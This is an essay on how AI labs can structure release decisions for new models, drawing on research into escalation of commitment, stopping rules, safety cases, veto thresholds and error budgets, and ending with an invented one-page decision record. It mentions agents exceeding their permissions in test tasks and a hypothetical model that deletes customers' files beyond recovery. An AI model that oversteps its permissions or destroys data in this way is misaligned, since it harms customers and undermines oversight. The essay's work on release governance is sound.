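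The act could not have prevented that. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the act prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency can therefore describe the no-action alternative fairly and then reject it for poor reasons. In 2025 the court also told judges to defer more to agencies about what these studies should contain.

The council's 1981 guidance is still useful for describing the no-change option. Under that guidance, if refusing a railway would lead somebody to build a road instead, the agency should count the extra lorries as an effect of no action. Similarly, a lab should count what users and its own staff will do if it holds back a candidate model.

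The British Treasury's Green Book, a guide to judging public spending, asks officials to compare every proposal with "business as usual". The 2022 edition requires this even if carrying on as before would be unacceptable, because it serves as a benchmark. Business as usual may have little chance of winning, since officials normally set a proposal's objectives first and it will rarely meet them. But the Green Book also asks for a "do minimum" option that meets only the essential objectives. For a lab, this could be the current model with better safeguards, which is a stronger alternative to launching a new model than leaving the current one unchanged.

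Listing the no-change option takes little effort but probably has a small effect. In experiments on opportunity costs, reminding people what they would keep by refusing an offer changed some choices without reversing clear majorities. The option also needs someone who wants it to win. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a genuine dissenter had more original ideas than groups with an appointed devil's advocate. A lab would do better to find a reviewer who already prefers the current model than to assign someone to defend it.

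### Setting the limit before the results

Suppose a lab decides in January not to release any model that exceeds its permissions in more than 1% of test tasks. If a candidate model does so in 3% of tasks in March, nobody has to argue for holding it back, because the lab has already agreed not to release a model with that result.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested such rules on senior executives, who had to decide whether to keep a failing new product on the market. All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information chose to withdraw the product, but between 45% and 100% of the executives kept it, depending on the version of the exercise.

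The researchers then tried five remedies. Giving executives better information did little, and so did letting them set their own stopping rule at launch. Having executives commit to a ready-made rule or bringing in a new decision-maker worked best. If AI labs behave similarly, the team that wants to launch a model should not choose the limit for it.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, also found that minimum targets worked well when missing one would lead to a change of policy. Making failure less threatening was another of the best remedies they tried. Similarly, according to *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006), a former chief executive of Eastman Kodak counted a product team as a success if it rightly abandoned its idea, and called one such project "the world's fastest failure".

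Simonson and Staw's third remedy was to judge people by how they reached a decision instead of by its result. This remedy now looks doubtful. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a 2021 study that failed to reproduce the effect in two experiments, the second with a stronger version of the treatment. That study was about accountability, so it isn't evidence against minimum targets.

Stopping rules can make people more likely to continue when a result falls just short of the threshold. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 MBA students a case about a company that made emission valves. Some students were given a stopping rule that required a market share of at least 25%. All of them then learned that the product's share had slipped to 23.75%. Of those with the rule, 73% chose to continue, compared with 51% of those without it. The students with the rule also saw the result as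 less negative. Liang suggests that they had started to aim for 25% instead of the company's original, higher goal, and felt they were nearly there.

A second experiment used a limit of 10% and a share of 9.5%. Of the students given the rule, 60% continued, compared with 43% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Both experiments tested only near misses, and students could break the rule by choosing to continue. A lab could prevent such overrides by making its limit binding, so that a result of 1.2% would hold the model back just as 3% would.

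Medicine offers evidence from real decisions. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large, publicly funded US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Only two of the 25 published later found one, and by then researchers had to register the main outcome in advance. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since newer treatments may have had to compete with better care.

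Registering a plan does not guarantee that people follow it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found discrepancies between the planned and reported outcomes in 58 of them. All five journals had endorsed guidelines against such discrepancies.

A limit also has little effect if the lab can keep testing until it gets the answer it wants. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2020) studied 2,101 commercial A/B tests whose owners could see the results every day, and found that some stopped a test when the result became statistically significant. If two versions of a product are equally good, someone who checks five times and stops at the first significant difference has about a 14% chance of finding one, instead of the intended 5%. Similarly, a faulty model with a 20% chance of passing a safety test has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three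 independent attempts.

The biggest weakness of a stopping rule is that people can rewrite it when it is about to stop them. In 1985 the US Congress set yearly limits on the budget deficit, backed by automatic spending cuts, to balance the budget by 1991. Two years later it moved the date to 1993, and in 1990 it replaced the limits. Similarly, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4.

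Labs sometimes have good reason to change a release rule, because a limit set before testing may turn out to measure the wrong thing. They could still correct their rules if every change applied only to later models. A lab would sometimes have to withhold a model that the corrected rule would allow, but nobody could get a model released by rewriting the rule that blocked it.

### Handing the decision to somebody else

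Liang's students were less likely to continue with a failing product if somebody else had launched it. Without a stopping rule, 35% of these newcomers continued, compared with about two-thirds of those who had launched it themselves. But the newcomers were just as vulnerable to a near miss, and 69% of them continued when they had the 25% rule.

Some evidence also comes from outside the classroom. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested separating first decisions from later ones in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. When senior executives left, banks tended to set aside more money for bad loans and to write more of them off. Bad loans did not predict departures, which makes it less likely that the losses drove the executives out.

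The new executives may have been wrong about some loans. A newcomer can blame early losses on the previous management, and so may write off too much. Similarly, a new head of product might cancel a predecessor's model partly to get a fresh start.

Knowing that someone else will soon take over can also make people more honest. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied a bank in Argentina whose loan officers both managed firms' loans and reported on how risky those firms were. A downgrade late in the relationship reflected badly on the officer. The bank recommended that officers hand over a firm after three years.

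During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic and less accurate. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 on a five-point scale were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, the gap in default rates between the two groups was 28 percentage points. Officers who kept their firms also became more accurate in the third year, so the prospect of a handover explains the improvement.

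The officers had good reason to report bad news before leaving, because the damage to their careers was two to four times greater if a successor exposed it. A lab could announce at the start of a project that another team will inspect the model before launch. The launch team would then have a reason to report problems early.

*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and changes of decision-maker reduced escalation at a bank, but that some lenders resisted downgrading risky borrowers, possibly to avoid the attention a downgrade would bring. If a lab brings in a new decision-maker only after somebody reports a serious problem, staff could have a similar reason not to report problems. Changing decision-makers on a fixed schedule avoids this.

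A new decision-maker may also start with the wrong beliefs. In a version of the valve case, Biyalogorsky and colleagues gave all participants an optimistic forecast, then asked some to decide whether to launch the product and told the others that their boss would decide. The researchers excluded the few people who decided against a launch or probably would have, and 68 of the remaining 130 (52%) kept the product after it had started to fail. After the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs about the product, involvement in the launch made no clear difference to whether they kept it. A new decision-maker at a lab should therefore read the test results before the launch plan.

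Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), two of whom worked on the 1997 study, question whether the remedy is always needed. Their paper *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* reports counterintuitive results for projects with real options, in which a company can change course as it learns more. A gated release that may later become a general one is one such project. A new decision maker also knows less about the model, so the people who built it should still give evidence.

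### Making the launch team prove its case

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release a model. They make a claim, such as "this agent is unlikely to cause severe harm on customers' computers", break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. If any step is missing, the case fails without a reviewer having to prove that the agent is dangerous.

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The number of accidents this has prevented is hard to estimate because the industry also changed in other ways after the disaster.

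A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. In his official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found the document full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would ask them to look for ways it could be unsafe. A lab can ask one team to do this without treating an unsuccessful search as permission to launch. The launch team would still have to show that the search was good enough to find dangers, so the searchers would not have to prove the launch unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers were expected to do before the Challenger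 launch.

AI developers may also be unable to make a strong safety case for their most capable models. Ryan Greenblatt predicted in January 2025 that companies were unlikely to produce safety cases that gave high confidence if very powerful AI arrived soon. A lab that cannot meet its own standard will have to stop releasing such models or accept weaker arguments, and commercial pressure favours the latter. Accepting weaker arguments would be harder if an outside body decided whether a case was good enough, as Britain's offshore regulator does.

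### How many objections should stop a release?

In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which any one manager can approve a project with organisations in which several must agree. Requiring agreement lets fewer bad projects through but blocks more good ones.

A lab can trade off releasing bad models against blocking good ones by choosing how many objections it takes to stop a release. Suppose five reviewers judge a model independently, and each objects to a bad model 40% of the time and to a good one 5% of the time. The chance that nobody objects to a bad model is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so if one objection is enough to stop a release, the lab will catch about 92% of bad models. It will also block about 23% of good ones, because the chance that nobody objects to a good model is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

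To see which rule is best, suppose 10 of every 100 candidates are bad and every release brings a benefit of 10. The last two columns show each rule's total loss compared with perfect decisions, first for a harm of 200 per bad model and then for a harm of 20.

| Objections needed | Bad models stopped | Good models stopped | Loss if harm is 200 | Loss if harm is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 23% | 351 | 211 |
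| 2 | 66% | 2% | 661 | 54 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.1% | 1,298 | 69 |

When a bad model does great harm, letting one reviewer stop the release is the best rule, even though it blocks nearly a quarter of good models. Requiring two objections is better when the harm is mild. A simple majority, which takes three objections, is never the best rule in this example.

Few studies have tested such theories on real organisations. *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (2019) calls the empirical research on organisational design "rather scant" and attributes this to a shortage of detailed data. One exception is Felipe Csaszar's 2012 study of more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions at 609 mutual funds. Funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones, as Sah and Stiglitz's theory predicts.

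The percentages in the table depend on the reviewers judging independently. If all five read the same memo and adopt its conclusion, they act as one reviewer, and any of the three rules will stop 40% of bad models and 5% of good ones. If they think alike half the time and independently the other half, a rule of one objection stops 66% of bad models, compared with 92% when they are always independent. A lab gains little from a sixth reviewer who relies on the same tests and reports to the same manager, and would gain more from one who uses different tests.

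A veto may also make people less willing to object. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this in 1998 with a model of juries that must be unanimous to convict. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. A juror with doubts may reason that eleven people can't all be wrong, and vote guilty too. If every juror does this, the jury can convict more innocent people than it would by majority vote. Serena Guarnaschelli and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory and published the results in 2000. Some people did vote this way, but the predicted rise in wrongful convictions did not appear.

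A reviewer with a veto also worries about being the one person who stopped a launch. If that worry made reviewers half as likely to object to a bad model, a single-objection rule would stop only 67% of bad models. Labs can reduce the worry by collecting reviewers' opinions privately before telling anyone how the others voted.

### Permission that runs out

Google uses "error budgets" to decide when engineers may change its software. If a service should work 99.9% of the time, its error budget is the remaining 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Developers can release changes while some of the budget is left. In an example policy that Google published in 2018, a team that has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks must halt all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its reliability target again.

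The freeze makes the no-change option the default without anyone having to oppose a particular launch. Developers and the staff who keep services running agree on the reliability target before they know whose project it will delay. Google's engineers say this has reduced arguments between the two groups, but that is the company's account of its own system, and nobody seems to have tested it in a controlled trial.

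A lab could set a similar budget for unauthorised actions by its agents. Once the agents had exceeded it, the lab could not replace the current model until the rate had fallen. But the current model may be causing the incidents, and the new one may reduce them. GPT-6 Astra caused far fewer unwanted outcomes in OpenAI's tests than the model it replaced, so a strict freeze would have kept the worse model in service. If the lab made an exception for repairs, product teams would have a reason to describe every launch as a repair.

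Error budgets also suit failures that are common and fairly minor. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each month, the budget will probably show nothing wrong for decades, and a freeze after the disaster will come too late. A lab would still need a separate limit for severe risks.

Permission can also expire unless somebody renews it. A gated release might end after 90 days, or an approval might lapse whenever engineers retrain the model. The danger is that renewal becomes routine. Under a US law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. A lab could make renewal harder by requiring new evidence and a different person's signature.

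### Writing opinions before the meeting

If reviewers write down their opinions before they talk, the lab learns what each of them thinks independently. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate facts such as the population density of Switzerland. When students saw one another's answers, their estimates became more alike, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

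Groups also tend to discuss what everybody already knows. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in which each member of a group held some information that the others lacked. These groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. A tester who has seen one strange conversation with a candidate model also has information that the others lack, and may never mention it if the meeting is about average scores.

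The Delphi method adds a second step, in which experts who have answered anonymously see a summary of the group's answers and reasons and then revise their own. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. That is encouraging, but it is based on only eight studies, and many of the tasks were forecasts or general-knowledge questions.

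Written opinions can still fail if reviewers know what their manager wants or write vaguely because a court might one day read the file. The form should therefore ask a specific question that requires a definite answer, such as how likely the candidate is to do more harm than the current model over the next six weeks.

A premortem asks people to imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method in 2007, cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues as evidence that imagining an event as having happened improves people's ability to identify the reasons for it by 30%. But the study analysed the explanations people gave and did not test whether those explanations correctly predicted anything.

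Klein and two colleagues ran a more direct test in 2010, with 178 people who assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it or listed its advantages and disadvantages. This could help a launch team that is overconfident, but not one whose confidence is justified. A premortem on the launch alone would also unfairly favour the no-change option, so reviewers should imagine two failures, one in which the new model did serious harm and another in which users suffered because the lab had kept the old one.

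### A one-page decision record

The record below is for an invented release in which a lab wants to replace its coding agent, Model A, with Model B. The best-supported procedures in it are a limit that the launch team did not set, a new decision-maker and separate written opinions. It also includes a fair description of the no-change option, two imagined failures and an expiry date, which have less evidence behind them but take little time. Model B narrowly misses its limit, the situation in which Liang's students were most tempted to carry on.

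| Entry | What the lab wrote |
|---|---|
| Question | Which model should customers have from 16 March to 27 April? |
| If nobody signs | Customers keep Model A. |
| Option 1: keep A | A exceeds its permissions in 0.8% of test tasks. Customers go without B's improvements for six weeks. Engineers add a second check on A's riskiest commands and try to repair B. |
| Option 2: release B to everyone | B finishes tasks a third faster and makes fewer factual errors. It exceeds its permissions in 1.2% of test tasks (60 of 5,000, with a margin of error of 0.3 points). |
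| Option 3: release B to 500 volunteers | Fewer customers are at risk, but B is just as likely to misbehave on each task. The trial may reveal faults that the tests missed. |
| Limit, which the safety team set on 12 January | No release of any kind if the measured rate is above 1%. Engineers may repair B and retest it once, on new tasks. Changes to this limit apply only to later models. |
| Objections needed to stop a release that meets the limit | One if the harm could be severe or permanent, otherwise two. |
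| Written opinions, 9 March, before any discussion | Three of the five reviewers would release B. Two object, because B sometimes deletes files that customers cannot recover. |
| Imagined failure of B | B deletes a hospital's appointment records while tidying a database. |
| Imagined failure of A | A misses a security flaw that B would have found, and thieves use it. |
| Would we switch back? | Yes. If customers already had B, we would restore A until we had fixed the deletions. |
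| Use by our own staff | B may run only on isolated computers with copied data. This permission ends on 27 April. |
| Decision-maker | A manager from another product, who read the test results before the launch plan. |
| Decision, 11 March | Keep A. B's measured rate is above the limit. |
| Next decision, 27 April | If B passes the retest and no objection stops it, the manager may approve it for 90 days. The approval lapses if engineers retrain B. |
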